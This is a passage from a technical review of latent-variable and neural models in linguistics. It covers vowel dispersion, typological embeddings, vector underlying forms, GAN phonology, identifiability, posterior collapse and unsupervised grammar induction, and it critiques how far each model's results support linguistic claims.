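With 50 phones, dispersion lowers the model's cross-entropy by 8.85 nats, which makes a typical held-out vowel system about 7,000 times more probable. With 25 phones, removing dispersion makes such a system about 170 times more probable. Whether the results support dispersion as a phonetic principle therefore depends on how finely the model divides the vowel space. Going from 25 phones to 50 also has a much larger effect than dispersion, lowering the full model's cross-entropy by 58 nats.

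There is a reasonable case for trusting the lower rows. When Cotterell and Eisner let the fitting procedure choose the number of phones, it ended at 57, which also gave the best score of all, and dispersion helped there. They explain the upper rows by noting that the most common vowels are already far apart. A model that only learns which vowels are common will tend to produce well-spread systems, even though nothing in it pushes vowels apart. The rest of the model thus compensates for the missing dispersion assumption, so the result with 25 phones isn't good evidence against dispersion.

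The lower rows have a different problem. With 100 phones, many are close neighbours, so a model that picks each one independently will often pick several versions of [i] for one language. Cotterell and Eisner had anticipated this problem for independent choices in a continuous vowel space. No language in the data would have such near-duplicates, because a linguist who can't distinguish two vowels doesn't list them as two. Some of the 29.5-nat advantage of dispersion with 100 phones therefore probably comes from preventing near-duplicates, whereas the theory makes the stronger claim that vowels spread out across the available space. A fairer test might compare the full model with one that only forbids near-duplicates.

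The figures are also rather uncertain. The sum over assignments is too large to compute, so Cotterell and Eisner estimated each held-out probability from the harmonic mean of 50 samples. A few samples with very low probability can dominate this average, and the study gives no margins of error. They also had the models predict a missing vowel from the rest of its system, for example a vowel with F1 at 499 hertz and F2 at 2199 hertz from the other two vowels. With 25 phones, the average error for one missing vowel was smaller with dispersion than without it (5.04 against 5.25), but with 50 phones it was larger (3.38 against 3.16). Both results are the reverse of the cross-entropy results. With 57 or 100 phones, dispersion improved both measures.

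Removing the warping made the model worse every time, by between 55 and 168 nats. This is strong evidence that the warping improves the model, but weaker evidence that it represents perception. Without it, every phone has to cover a circular patch of the same size in formant space, which describes vowels poorly whether or not perception is the reason. Cotterell and Eisner didn't compare the warping with a simple rescaling of the two formants, which might have produced part of the same improvement.

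Every version of the model kept the quality network, so focalization was never ablated. The network is also only loosely linked to the theory, which defines focal vowels as those with formants close together. The network will give a high score to any region where many languages happen to have a vowel.

Cotterell and Eisner write that the universal phones, one of their model's latent variables, are "not a substantive linguistic hypothesis" and describe them as a way of dividing the space into small regions. The 57 phones therefore should not be read as a discovery that human languages share 57 basic vowels. Cotterell and Eisner are less strict about this when they interpret their results. They note that 57 is close to the 50 symbols of the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) in their data, and suggest that linguists may have had the right idea about the number. A version that used the linguists'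 symbols as the phones did much worse, at 1,610 nats. They attribute this to fieldworkers often writing a common symbol such as [i] when the language has no similar vowel to contrast it with, even if [ɪ] would be more accurate.

The 2017 study shows how a model can score better for the wrong reasons. It modelled vowel systems as sets drawn from 53 IPA symbols, using data from 223 languages, and compared networks that placed vowels in an interpretable two-dimensional space with networks that used a space of many dimensions. A determinantal process can't use two-dimensional arrows directly, because three arrows in a plane span no volume, so every system with more than two vowels would have probability zero. Cotterell and Eisner therefore described each vowel by its closeness to a set of learned reference points in the plane. The uninterpretable version scored better, with a cross-entropy of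 8.00 against 10.29. But with so many dimensions, it could learn to treat each symbol separately, and could even learn which symbols phoneticians like to use. The advantage of dispersion over independent choice was 2.54 nats in the interpretable version and only 0.28 in the other.

### A distribution over grammars

Both vowel studies treat languages as independent draws from one distribution, although many languages are related. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, may have similar vowels because they share an ancestor, not because such systems are natural. Cotterell and Eisner reply that their distribution describes existing languages and can predict others that exist. They say a theory of natural languages would have to model how each language develops from its parent. Their reply is sound, but it limits what their results can support, since dispersion is supposed to explain why languages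 are the way they are.

*A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology* deals with relatedness more directly by testing on one branch of a language family at a time, such as Germanic. The probability that a language has a given grammatical property is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−**e** · **λ**))

where **λ** is the vector for the language, **e** is the vector for the property, and **e** · **λ** is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose verb-final order has the vector (2, 0) and postpositions have (1.8, 0.5). A language at (1.5, 0) then has verb-final order with probability 0.95 and postpositions with probability 0.94. For a language at (−1.5, 0), both fall to about 0.05. Properties with similar vectors therefore occur together. The axes themselves have no fixed meaning, because rotating all the vectors together would leave every prediction unchanged.

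The study used data from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical properties, and evaluated the model on 448 languages in 36 branches. For each branch, the study hid most of the known properties and trained the model on all other branches plus a varying amount of data from the branch itself. A second version of the model used language vectors from a network trained to predict the next character in Bible translations in 975 languages. The scores are F1 scores (unrelated to the formant), which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. Always guessing the most common value scores about 0.29.

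| Data from the same branch | Language vectors learned from the database | Language vectors pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The first row is the most relevant to claims about language in general. With no information about a branch, the model improves on guessing by only about 0.11. The high scores further down depend on data about other properties of the same language and about its close relatives. To predict a word-order property of German, for example, the model could apply a general correlation to another German property, or it could copy the answer from Dutch. The experiment doesn't separate these two routes, so the 0.98 doesn't measure how strong the universal correlations are.

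Copying can override a correlation. In the study's example, English has a type of stress that always occurs with "no fixed stress location" in the database. But the text-based vectors for English and Icelandic are close together, so the model may wrongly predict that English has initial stress, like Icelandic.

*A Probabilistic Generative Model of Linguistic Typology* also proposes a link to Chomsky's theory, describing the prior over language vectors as "spiritually at least, a universal grammar", the inborn knowledge that limits which languages are possible. But that prior is a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction. Everything the model learns about which properties go together is in the property vectors, which it fits to the database. No version of the model replaces the prior with a rival theory of universal grammar, so the good predictions don't support this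 link.

### Underlying forms as vectors

Phonology offers a more specific claim to test. The English past tense ending is pronounced [t] in *talked*, [d] in *saved* and [ɪd] in *acted*. Generative phonologists explain this variation by assuming that each morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, has a single underlying form. For the past tense ending, that form is /d/, and rules or ranked constraints derive the three pronunciations from it. Linguists have long disagreed about how much underlying forms can differ from anything people pronounce.

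In *Differentiable Generative Phonology*, Wu, Ponti and Cotterell (2021) made underlying forms about as abstract as they can be by representing each one as a vector of 200 numbers instead of a string of phonemes. Earlier probabilistic models had to search through possible strings, and none had covered a vocabulary of more than 1,000 forms. Vectors can change by small amounts, so the usual training method for neural networks can adjust them along with the weights, which makes much larger vocabularies manageable. The vectors have no phonetic interpretation, however, so a phonologist can measure how similar two of them are but can't read individual consonants from them.

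The model receives a list of morphemes, such as TALK plus PAST, without any spelling or sound, and has to produce the word one symbol at a time. It learns a vector for each morpheme from other words that contain it. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of using these vectors.

The first version averages the vectors of the word's morphemes, adds random noise, and uses the result as the word's underlying form throughout. This matches the traditional assumption that the underlying form doesn't change as the speaker pronounces the word. The second version computes a new weighted average of the vectors before each symbol. It might give more weight to TALK at the start of the word and to PAST at the end. Machine learning researchers call this attention. The third version has no underlying form for the word as a whole. It predicts the next symbol separately from each morpheme's vector, then takes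 a weighted average of the predictions.

Wu and colleagues tested all three on missing word forms in 28 languages.

| | Fixed underlying form | Shifting underlying form | No underlying form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, average of 28 languages | 93.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Average number of edits needed to correct a word | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, English | 90.9% | 44.8% | 37.7% |
| Accuracy, Irish | 85.6% | 54.8% | 29.2% |
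| Accuracy, Ukrainian | 85.7% | 69.8% | 78.1% |

The fixed version performed best in every language. Wu and colleagues conclude that the results support two tenets of generative phonology, that underlying forms are necessary and that they are independent of the surface forms. They write that the first holds "if one accepts the connection" between their vectors and traditional underlying forms.

Most of the argument depends on that condition. Phonologists usually use "underlying form" to mean the single stored form of a morpheme, and all three versions store exactly one vector per morpheme. The version with "no underlying form" lacks only the extra vector that combines the morphemes of a word. To test whether morphemes need a single stored form, Wu and colleagues would have needed a version that stores separate vectors for the same morpheme in different contexts, so that the endings of *talked*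 and *saved* share no vector.

The evidence that the combined vector is necessary is also weak. The shifting version has one and the third version doesn't, but their average accuracies differ by only 2.0 points. Irish alone accounts for nearly half of that difference, and the third version was more accurate in eight languages, including Russian, Polish and Ukrainian.

The 17-point gap between the fixed and shifting versions is much more robust, but it may be due to engineering. In the fixed version, the network that chooses each symbol always has information from every morpheme in the word. In the shifting version, attention can move away from a morpheme that is still relevant, such as the tense while the model is spelling the stem of *ran*. The third version makes each prediction from a single morpheme. The three versions therefore differ in how easily information reaches the output, as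 well as in what they assume about underlying forms.

The two losing versions seem to be poor examples of their kind. An English model that gets fewer than half of the missing forms right is weak, given how regular most English inflection is. Wu and colleagues call the success of the fixed version surprising, because models with attention usually outperform models without it on this type of task. But standard inflection systems read the dictionary form as a string of letters, and attention helps them keep track of which letter they are copying or changing. Here attention covers only a few vectors, one for each morpheme. A convincing ablation would start from a shifting version that performs about as well as a standard inflection system, then show that fixing the underlying form improves it.

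Another difficulty is that the 28-language test used ordinary spelling. English writes *talked* and *saved* with the same *-ed*, which hides the difference between [t] and [d] that the underlying form is supposed to explain. German likewise writes *Zug* ("train") with a *g* that speakers pronounce as [k]. In such cases the spelling already contains part of the phonological analysis. Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on phonetic transcriptions, with 1,000 nouns and verbs each from Dutch, English and German, and the fixed version again did better. This result is more relevant to phonology, although the three languages are closely related.

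Wu and colleagues also looked for familiar patterns among the vectors. In Turkish, the vowels of many suffixes change to match those of the stem, a pattern called vowel harmony. Front vowels follow front vowels, and back vowels follow back vowels. When they plotted the Turkish vectors in two dimensions, stems with front vowels and stems with back vowels formed separate groups. This is consistent with the model having learned harmony. But a stem's vector must contain information about its vowels anyway, or the model couldn't spell the stem, so some grouping by vowel would be likely even in a language without harmony.

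### Finding out what a latent variable does

Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, works in the opposite order. He trains a network that turns a list of random numbers into speech, then tries to work out what each number controls. He calls the numbers latent variables, although nobody assigns them meanings beforehand. His evidence comes from changing their values and listening to the result.

The networks are generative adversarial networks, which have two competing parts. A generator produces sound from the random numbers, and a discriminator learns to distinguish that sound from real recordings. The generator never receives the recordings and improves only by learning to produce sound that the discriminator classifies as real. Beguš compares this to a child learning to speak by imitation.

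The first results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the method works. English speakers release a puff of air after the [p] in *pit* but not after the [p] in *spit*. In *Generative Adversarial Phonology*, Beguš (2020) trained a generator with 100 latent variables on 5,463 short clips that began with [p], [t] or [k], or with [s] followed by one of them. The generator learned the pattern imperfectly. In its output, the interval between the consonant's release and the start of the vowel's vibration was 1.6 times as long without [s] as with it, compared with 2.3 times in the recordings. In 12% of its outputs with [s], the interval was longer than in any recording with [s].

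Beguš then marked which of 3,800 outputs contained [s] and used regression to find the seven latent variables that predicted it most strongly. Setting all seven to the end of their training range that favoured [s] raised its frequency from 7% of outputs to 73%. A single variable could raise it to 96%, but only when set to −25, far outside its training range of −1 to 1. The 73% result is therefore better evidence of what the network had learned, and it suggests that the network spread control of [s] over several variables.

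*CiwGAN and fiwGAN* (Beguš 2020) introduced a design that encourages clearer categories. Some of the generator's inputs form a code, in which one position is 1 and the rest are 0, and a third network has to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator therefore has to make the code audible, for instance by assigning each position to a different word. *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Beguš 2021) used this design to turn a plain form into a reduplicated one, in which part of the word is repeated, by changing two variables. *Basic syntax from speech* (2023) reports that networks trained only on single spoken words began to produce two or three joined together.

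More recent work has applied the method to harder cases, with mixed results. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) tested whether a network could discover the four tones of Mandarin, which distinguish words by pitch. They trained three models on recordings of isolated syllables, one on three male speakers, one on three female speakers and one on all six. They measured how much of the variation in pitch the code explained. It explained 12% in the model trained on male speakers and about 2% in each of the others, compared with the 27% explained by tone in the real recordings.

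Schenck and Beguš say it is unclear why the female voices were harder, since their wider pitch range should have made the tones easier to learn. With only one model per set of recordings, the difference could also be due to random starting values. Schenck and Beguš set the number of categories to four, so the model trained on male voices didn't discover how many tones Mandarin has. It did learn, without labels, to use pitch to make the four categories audible, when it might have used the speaker's identity or some other property. This modestly supports their how-possibly claim that a learner without language-specific machinery could acquire tones.

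They also suggest that the model trained on all six speakers resembles a child partway through learning. It produced rough versions of the falling tone and the high tone, the two that children master first. However, Schenck and Beguš doubt that the causes are the same. Linguists mostly explain the preference for falling over rising tones by how people produce them, and the network has no vocal tract. They think a more likely cause is that the falling tone is easier to distinguish from the others. *Vowel length contrasts in deep learning* (Kat, 2026) applies the method to long and short vowels in Thai, Vietnamese and Cantonese and reports similarities both to typical human learners and to people with autism spectrum disorder. It is hard to count these similarities as evidence for a specific account of either group, because they fit both.

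In *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025) also looked inside the generator, using a network with nine words, one for each position in the code. The weights for each word form a grid with one dimension for time, so the researchers could cut out the column that produced a particular vowel. Columns for similar vowels tended to have similar weights, even in different words, which suggests that the network hadn't stored each word as an unanalysed whole. But three copies of the column for the vowel in *suit*, placed side by side, produced an [s] followed by a vowel. What a column produces therefore depends on its neighbours, so it isn't a phoneme in the linguist's sense. Single latent variables don't always match single sound properties either. In a later paper, Ferenc Šegedin notes that controlling nasality in a test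 on nasal vowels took two variables together.

That later paper, Ferenc Šegedin's *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs* (2025), comes close to an ablation. He trained some networks on six words, including *scope*, *gasp* and *whisky*, in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, and others on a set that included *sap* and *bossy*, where it does. He then skipped the layer that stores whole words and fed random values straight into the later layers. If the restriction on [s] existed only as part of the stored words, it should have disappeared.

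When the skipped layer had the usual 1,024 channels, the output contained almost no recognizable speech, but with eight channels it still sounded like speech and followed the restriction. Across the eight-channel networks, training on the restricted words lengthened the interval between [s] and the next vowel by about 21 milliseconds in normal output. Ferenc Šegedin found no significant change in this effect when he skipped the layer, and concludes that the later layers account for the restriction. However, his estimates imply that the effect shrank by about 8 milliseconds, with a standard error of 6. The later layers evidently account for some of the restriction, but the data don't rule out a contribution from the word layer.

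Changing a vector and measuring the resulting sound also works in networks that were not designed with latent variables. *[b] = [d]* (2026) studied speech models that learn from unlabelled recordings, and looked for directions in their hidden representations that correspond to phonological features. For example, [d] differs from [t] in voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, so adding that difference to [p] should give [b]. When the researchers added more or less of a feature's direction and converted the result to sound, the acoustic measurements changed as phonetic theory predicts for every feature they tested. The method also worked on speech sounds that had not occurred in training.

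The changes from unvoiced to voiced were gradual. People pronounce voiced sounds with varying amounts of vibration, and a model of recorded speech has to represent that variation even if voicing is, as many phonologists hold, a feature that a sound either has or lacks. The gradual changes are therefore not necessarily evidence against that view.

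## Checking that the data determine the learned structure

A good fit shows that one latent structure can predict the data, but a different structure might predict them just as well. If one does, the structure the researcher found depends on something besides the data, such as the starting values, the fitting algorithm or an assumption she didn't notice making.

Latent structure is identifiable if, given the model's assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. When it isn't identifiable, collecting more text doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Two small proofs show how easily identifiability fails.

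### Same probabilities, different structure

Take a language with a single word, *a*, whose sentences are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. One grammar for it has the rules S → a S, with probability *p*, and S → a, with probability 1 − *p*. Another has S → S a, with probability *p*, and S → a, with probability 1 − *p*. To build a sentence of *n* words, either grammar uses its longer rule *n* − 1 times and its shorter rule once. Each sentence has only one tree in each grammar, so both give it the probability

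p(n words) = pⁿ⁻¹ (1 − p)

But the first grammar groups *aaa* as [a [a a]], and the second groups it as [[a a] a]. The two grammars assign different structures to every sentence of three or more words, yet both would fit even an infinite corpus equally well. They also have the same number of rules of the same length, so a prior that favours simple grammars, like the one Perfors and colleagues used, can't separate them. A prior that favoured right-branching trees could, but then the direction of branching would be assumed rather than learned from the data.

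The other proof concerns vectors. Suppose a model describes each sentence with two latent numbers, each drawn from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A neural network called the decoder turns the two numbers into a probability for every sentence. In the fitted model, the first number happens to control whether the subject is plural, and the second whether the verb is in the past tense.

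The prior density of a pair of numbers depends only on its distance from the origin. Rotating every point by 45 degrees doesn't change that distance, so it leaves the prior as it was. Now replace the decoder with one that first rotates the point back and then does what the old decoder did. If **z** is the original vector, R the rotation and **z′** = R**z**, then

p(x) = ∫ p(x | **z**) p(**z**) d**z** = ∫ p(x | R⁻¹**z′**) p(**z′**) d**z′**

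The new model gives every sentence *x* the same probability as before, but each number is now an equal mixture of plurality and tense. This is also why the axes of the language vectors in the typology model had no fixed meaning, and it is a reason not to interpret single entries of vector-valued underlying forms.

If the decoder is flexible enough, the data do not determine the distances between points either. A rotation preserves these distances, but turning each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin changes them and still leaves the prior unchanged. The decoder can undo this change, so the model fits the data equally well.

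### Which assumptions make structure identifiable

The second proof uses a special property of the Gaussian, but the problem is more general. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied models meant to learn "disentangled" vectors, in which each number corresponds to a single factor behind the data. They proved that for any prior over two or more independent latent numbers, there are infinitely many ways to remix the numbers so that each new one depends on all the old ones, while the distribution of the observed data stays the same. The theorem assumes that the decoder can be any function. Without further assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can tell from the data alone which version is right.

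The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a particular model may be unable to represent the remixed versions. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images, using six methods, six strengths of each method's main setting and 50 random seeds. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without access to the true factors. The experiments used only images, but linguists who search for unlabelled structure face the same difficulty.

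*Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* (Hsu, Kakade and Liang, 2012) gives a test for grammars that a researcher can run before fitting a model. The researcher picks parameter values at random and computes how much a small change in each parameter would change each observable probability. If some combination of small changes leaves all the observable probabilities the same, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Checking that there are at least as many observable probabilities as parameters is not enough. With two categories and four words, one of the paper's restricted grammars has 10 parameters, and two-word sentences supply 16 probabilities, but the grammar is still not identifiable because some of those probabilities are redundant.

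Their definition allows for grammars that differ only in the names of their categories, because renaming categories doesn't change a grammar's predictions. This is partly why the symbol numbers in Kim's grammars had no fixed meaning. The definition also ignores exceptional cases, such as a grammar whose categories all produce the same words.

Even with these allowances, ordinary probabilistic context-free grammars were not identifiable from sentences of three, four or five words, and Hsu and colleagues believe that the same is true at every length. Grammars became identifiable from sentences of three or four words if the left and right parts of each phrase were generated independently. Simple dependency models, which link words directly instead of grouping them into phrases, were identifiable from sentences of three or more words. A version that treats left and right dependents alike can't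 be identified from two-word sentences, because the data don't show which word depends on the other.

These results are limited because all of these models treat every tree shape as equally probable, and only the categories and words depend on the parameters. The test therefore shows whether data can determine rule probabilities, but not whether they can determine which way the tree branches, which was the problem in the one-word language. Hsu and colleagues also ran the test only on vocabularies of two to eight words.

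This work is somewhat encouraging for linguists because restricting a model can make its parameters identifiable, but the restriction has to be defensible. A grammar that treats English verbs and their objects as independent choices gains identifiability from a false assumption.

### Latent variables that carry no information

A named latent variable can also end up unused. This often happens in variational autoencoders, models in which one network estimates the posterior of a latent variable from a sentence and a decoder predicts the sentence from that variable. Training maximizes

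(expected log probability of the sentence given **z**) − KL(posterior of **z** ‖ prior of **z**)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior departs from the prior, and is zero when they are the same. If the decoder also receives the preceding words at each step, as in most language models, it may predict the next word well without using **z**. In that case, the optimal solution is to leave the posterior equal to the prior for every sentence, which machine learning researchers call posterior collapse. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) describes it as a well-known problem for text.

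Suppose a latent variable is meant to record whether a sentence is a statement or a question, with prior probability 0.5 for each. If the decoder gives the sentence the same probability either way, then by Bayes' rule the posterior is also 0.5 for each. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the exact posterior collapses to the prior if and only if, at the fitted parameter values, changing the latent variable does not change the probability of the data.

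Better optimization won't necessarily prevent posterior collapse. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived that collapse occurs once the variance of the decoder's noise exceeds the variance of the data in their most variable direction. The model can then treat every pattern in the data as noise. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) proposes calling this "latent variable collapse", because the data contain no recoverable signal of the variable.

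Posterior collapse is not evidence that the structure is absent from language. A decoder that sees the preceding words may keep the same information in hidden representations that don't correspond to anything in the theory. But a linguist can't interpret the collapsed latent variable, because its values come entirely from the prior she chose. She can check for collapse by computing the KL term on held-out sentences, where a value close to zero means the variable has collapsed.

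### Better fit can mean worse word classes

Even when structure is identifiable, a fitting algorithm may fail to find it. The fractional-count procedure described for the telescope grammar is expectation-maximization (EM). No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to the parameter values improves the fit even though very different values would fit better.

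Johnson (2007), in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?*, used EM to learn parts of speech from unlabeled *Wall Street Journal* text. His model gives every word a hidden state that depends on the previous word's state. He then matched the 50 states to linguists' part-of-speech tags, with at most one state per tag. Ten runs that differed only in their random starting values gave between 38% and 45% of words the correct tag.

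He also tried Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method whose samples should eventually stop depending on the starting point. After 50,000 rounds, runs that began with a higher likelihood still had a higher likelihood, so the samplers had not converged.

Several of his results imply that a higher likelihood doesn't always give better word classes. Accuracy often fell during the first few rounds of EM, while the likelihood was rising, and recovered only after about 100 rounds. Reducing the number of states from 50 to 25 raised average accuracy from 40% to 46%. Yet the best possible fit with 50 states is at least as good as the best with 25, because a larger model can reproduce a smaller one by duplicating states.

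Johnson's explanation is that EM spreads words fairly evenly over its states, whereas six tags cover more than 55% of the words in the corpus. A prior that favoured uneven classes raised accuracy to 47%. However, when he let several states count as the same tag, plain EM scored 62% and the model with the prior scored 50%. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how the researcher links states to tags.

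Goldberg, Adler and Elhadad (2008) replied with *EM Can Find Pretty Good HMM POS-Taggers (When Given a Good Start)*. If the starting point makes the difference, whatever a researcher used to construct a good one is among her assumptions.

A better search would fix the problem of Johnson's local optima, but it would worsen the one Goldwater and colleagues found in word segmentation, where the wrong answer was far more probable than the right one.

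### Latent trees that help with a task

Objectives other than likelihood can also leave structure undetermined. Around 2017, several groups trained networks to build a tree over each sentence and use it to perform a task, without showing them any correct trees. Some of these networks outperformed similar ones that used trees from a standard parser, which suggested that the networks might have learned a better grammar of English. In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) examined the trees that such networks built.

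Williams and colleagues rebuilt two of the models. ST-Gumbel repeatedly scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases and merges the highest-scoring pair. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and at each step either takes in another word or merges the last two items. They trained each model five times on nearly a million sentence pairs to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

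They compared trees by F1, which is 100 when two trees contain the same phrases and 0 when they share none. The last row compares the trees with ones that always branch left, as in [[[a b] c] d].

| | ST-Gumbel | RL-SPINN | RL-SPINN, simpler word input | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (best run) | 69.5% | 67.3% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
| Agreement between runs (F1) | 49.9 | 92.7 | 98.5 | 32.6 |
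| Agreement with linguists' trees (F1) | 19.0 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 21.3 |
| Agreement with left-branching trees (F1) | 32.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 27.9 |

ST-Gumbel did better on its task than an ordinary recurrent network (69.1%) and a network that combined words in the same way but learned to parse from a standard parser's trees (68.1%). But its trees changed a great deal from run to run, and they matched the linguists' trees slightly less often than random trees did. The five runs also differed in settings such as the learning rate, so the random seed may not account for all of the disagreement. Runs of models that had learned from a parser's trees also differed in these settings, yet they agreed with each other at 67.6 to 73.2.

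RL-SPINN was almost perfectly stable because it had learned to merge whenever it could, regardless of the words. This produces a left-branching tree for nearly every sentence, so the network works much like an ordinary recurrent network. Stability is necessary for a claim that the data determine the structure but, as this case shows, it is not sufficient.

Parts of ST-Gumbel's behaviour were stable too. It grouped the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random trees. This produces sensible phrases when a sentence starts with *the* and a noun, but it also produces *Kings frequently*. The model attached a negative word to whatever came next about 67% of the time, twice the random rate, which suits some sentences but creates phrases such as *not at* in others. Someone who looked only at the sensible phrases could easily have concluded that the model had discovered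 determiners and negation.

The accuracy of random trees suggests why none of this hurt performance. A network given random trees scored 68.0%, and the same network given trees from a standard parser scored 68.2%. Having the right tree barely improves accuracy on this task, so success on it is hardly evidence about syntax. Williams and colleagues suggest that ST-Gumbel benefited from making shallow trees, which reduce the number of steps between a word and the final answer.

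### A parser that suits English

Matching the linguists' trees can also mislead if the procedure that produces the model's trees already favours the right shape. Shen and colleagues proposed the ordered-neurons network, a recurrent language model designed to forget information in an order that reflects phrase structure. They used it to compute a score for each word, assuming that the network forgets more when more phrases end. A simple parser splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score, then splits each part in the same way.

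In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) applied the same parser to an ordinary recurrent network. Its trees scored 47.0 against the linguists' trees, almost the same as the specialized network's 47.7, but it scored lower on sentences of up to ten words (60.1 compared with 65.1). When they reversed the parser, so that the highest-scoring word ended the left-hand part instead, the ordinary network's score fell to 33.8, even though the network itself was unchanged.

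The parser can't produce every tree. In *some trees grow branches leftwards*, the correct first split comes before *grow*. But *grow* still has the highest score in its own part, so the parser must separate it from *branches leftwards* next and can never form the phrase *grow branches*. It can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten, and the proportion approaches zero as sentences get longer. The trees it can produce tend to branch to the right. With random scores, it is twice as likely to make a phrase of the last few words as of the first few.

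English trees mostly branch to the right, so this bias raises F1. Dyer and colleagues estimated by simulation that random scores would give an F1 of 19.9 with the right-leaning parser and 16.8 with its mirror image. That difference is much smaller than the 13-point drop for the real network, so the bias does not seem to explain the whole drop. Some of the drop may come from English words such as *the* and *of*, which group with the words that follow them.

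Dyer and colleagues accept language-specific biases in a parser built for practical use. They object to such biases when the aim is to learn how children discover structure, because children learn languages of every type. They allow that a branching bias could be part of an account of children's learning if its proponents also specified how the child learns which way to branch.

### What neural grammar induction can do now

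The best current models for this purpose are neural probabilistic context-free grammars, like Kim's grammar with 30 unnamed symbols. In these grammars, a neural network computes the rule probabilities from a vector for each symbol.

*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hol-PCFG reaches an F1 of 64.6 on English newspaper text, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over five seeds. The original neural grammar of 2019 scored 50.8, and a baseline that always branches right scores 39.5. The highest possible score is 84.3, because the models use only two-way branches and linguists' trees sometimes have more.

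Some reported scores are higher. SN-PCFG, an earlier neural grammar, had a reported score of 65.1 from the text alone, but it averaged only 59.7 when Yamaki and colleagues retrained it with five seeds. Hol-PCFG reached 68.1 with a training objective that rewards phrases that recur in paraphrases written by a large language model. That model had learned from far more English than the newspaper corpus contains, so the 68.1 can't support a claim about what the corpus alone determines. *Probability Distribution Collapse* (Park and Kim, 2025) reports 70.2 without extra text, for a grammar guided by trees from three other parsers that had learned from the same corpus without annotation. Without that guidance, a 30-symbol version scored 46.2, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Guidance from the linguists' own trees raised the score only to 73.7.

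Park and Kim also found that many symbols in a neural grammar are near-copies of each other. In one pair from the original type of grammar, the two symbols shared 71% of the rules that made up most of their probability. Hol-PCFG has 4,096 phrase symbols, but that number is not evidence that English has 4,096 phrase types.

Yamaki and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that how well a model fits the data does not determine the structure it learns. They compared Hol-PCFG with SN-PCFG, which has rules of the same form but computes their probabilities with a different network. SN-PCFG fitted the English test sentences better, making a typical one about 13 times more probable, but its trees scored 59.7, compared with 64.6 for Hol-PCFG. In Chinese, the two models fitted almost equally well, but SN-PCFG scored 40.6 and Hol-PCFG scored 51.8.

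In German, SN-PCFG and Hol-PCFG had nearly the same scores, 49.4 and 49.0. But SN-PCFG found 99% of the infinitive phrases with *zu* ("to") and 38% of the adjective phrases, while Hol-PCFG found 56% and 61%. Yamaki and colleagues conclude that optimization led the two models to different grammars that fit about equally well. The small spread of Hol-PCFG over seeds in English therefore shows that this network reliably converges on its trees, but not that the data determine them.

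Both grammars select the left and right parts of a phrase independently of each other. Hsu and colleagues showed that this restriction made rule probabilities identifiable, but their guarantee assumed random tree shapes and unlimited data, so it doesn't carry over to these models.

Portelance and Jasbi make the theoretical case for such models in *On the goals of linguistic theory*. Chomsky distinguished an evaluation procedure, which is used to choose between proposed grammars, from a discovery procedure, which produces a grammar from a corpus. He thought discovery procedures were unrealistic, and linguists have mostly compared proposed grammars since. Neural grammar induction is a discovery procedure that assumes little more than a maximum number of categories and a general form for the rules. Portelance and Jasbi treat the untrained network and its training objective as a theory of possible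 grammars, and the trained model as the grammar of one language.

Portelance and Jasbi also use Chomsky's three standards for a theory. An observationally adequate grammar generates the right sentences. A descriptively adequate one also gives them the structures that speakers perceive, such as the two readings of *pancakes or bacon and eggs*. An explanatorily adequate theory accounts for why a learner acquires that grammar rather than another. They argue that a language model such as GPT-2 currently meets only the first standard, because nobody can reliably extract a grammar from it, but that researchers can aim for all three with grammar induction models.

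The argument seems right about what kind of object these models are, since their rules are explicit. But an English score of 64.6 out of a possible 84.3 suggests that no current model is descriptively adequate. The German results raise a more basic difficulty. If the grammar depends on how the network computes rule probabilities, that computation is part of the theory, and its proponents need a reason to think that children do something similar. Portelance and Jasbi also hope that induction models could show whether languages use only two-way branches, but a model restricted to two-way branches can't be used to test that.

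### Four checks, in order

The first check is to retrain the model with only the random seed changed, because this needs no new data. The researcher should compare the learned structures as well as the scores, since two runs can score the same with different trees. She should then repeat the comparison with a different type of model. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) reports that parsers of different types agreed with each other less than runs of the same type did, and attributes this to each type having its own bias. Phrases that both types of model find are more likely to be determined by the data.

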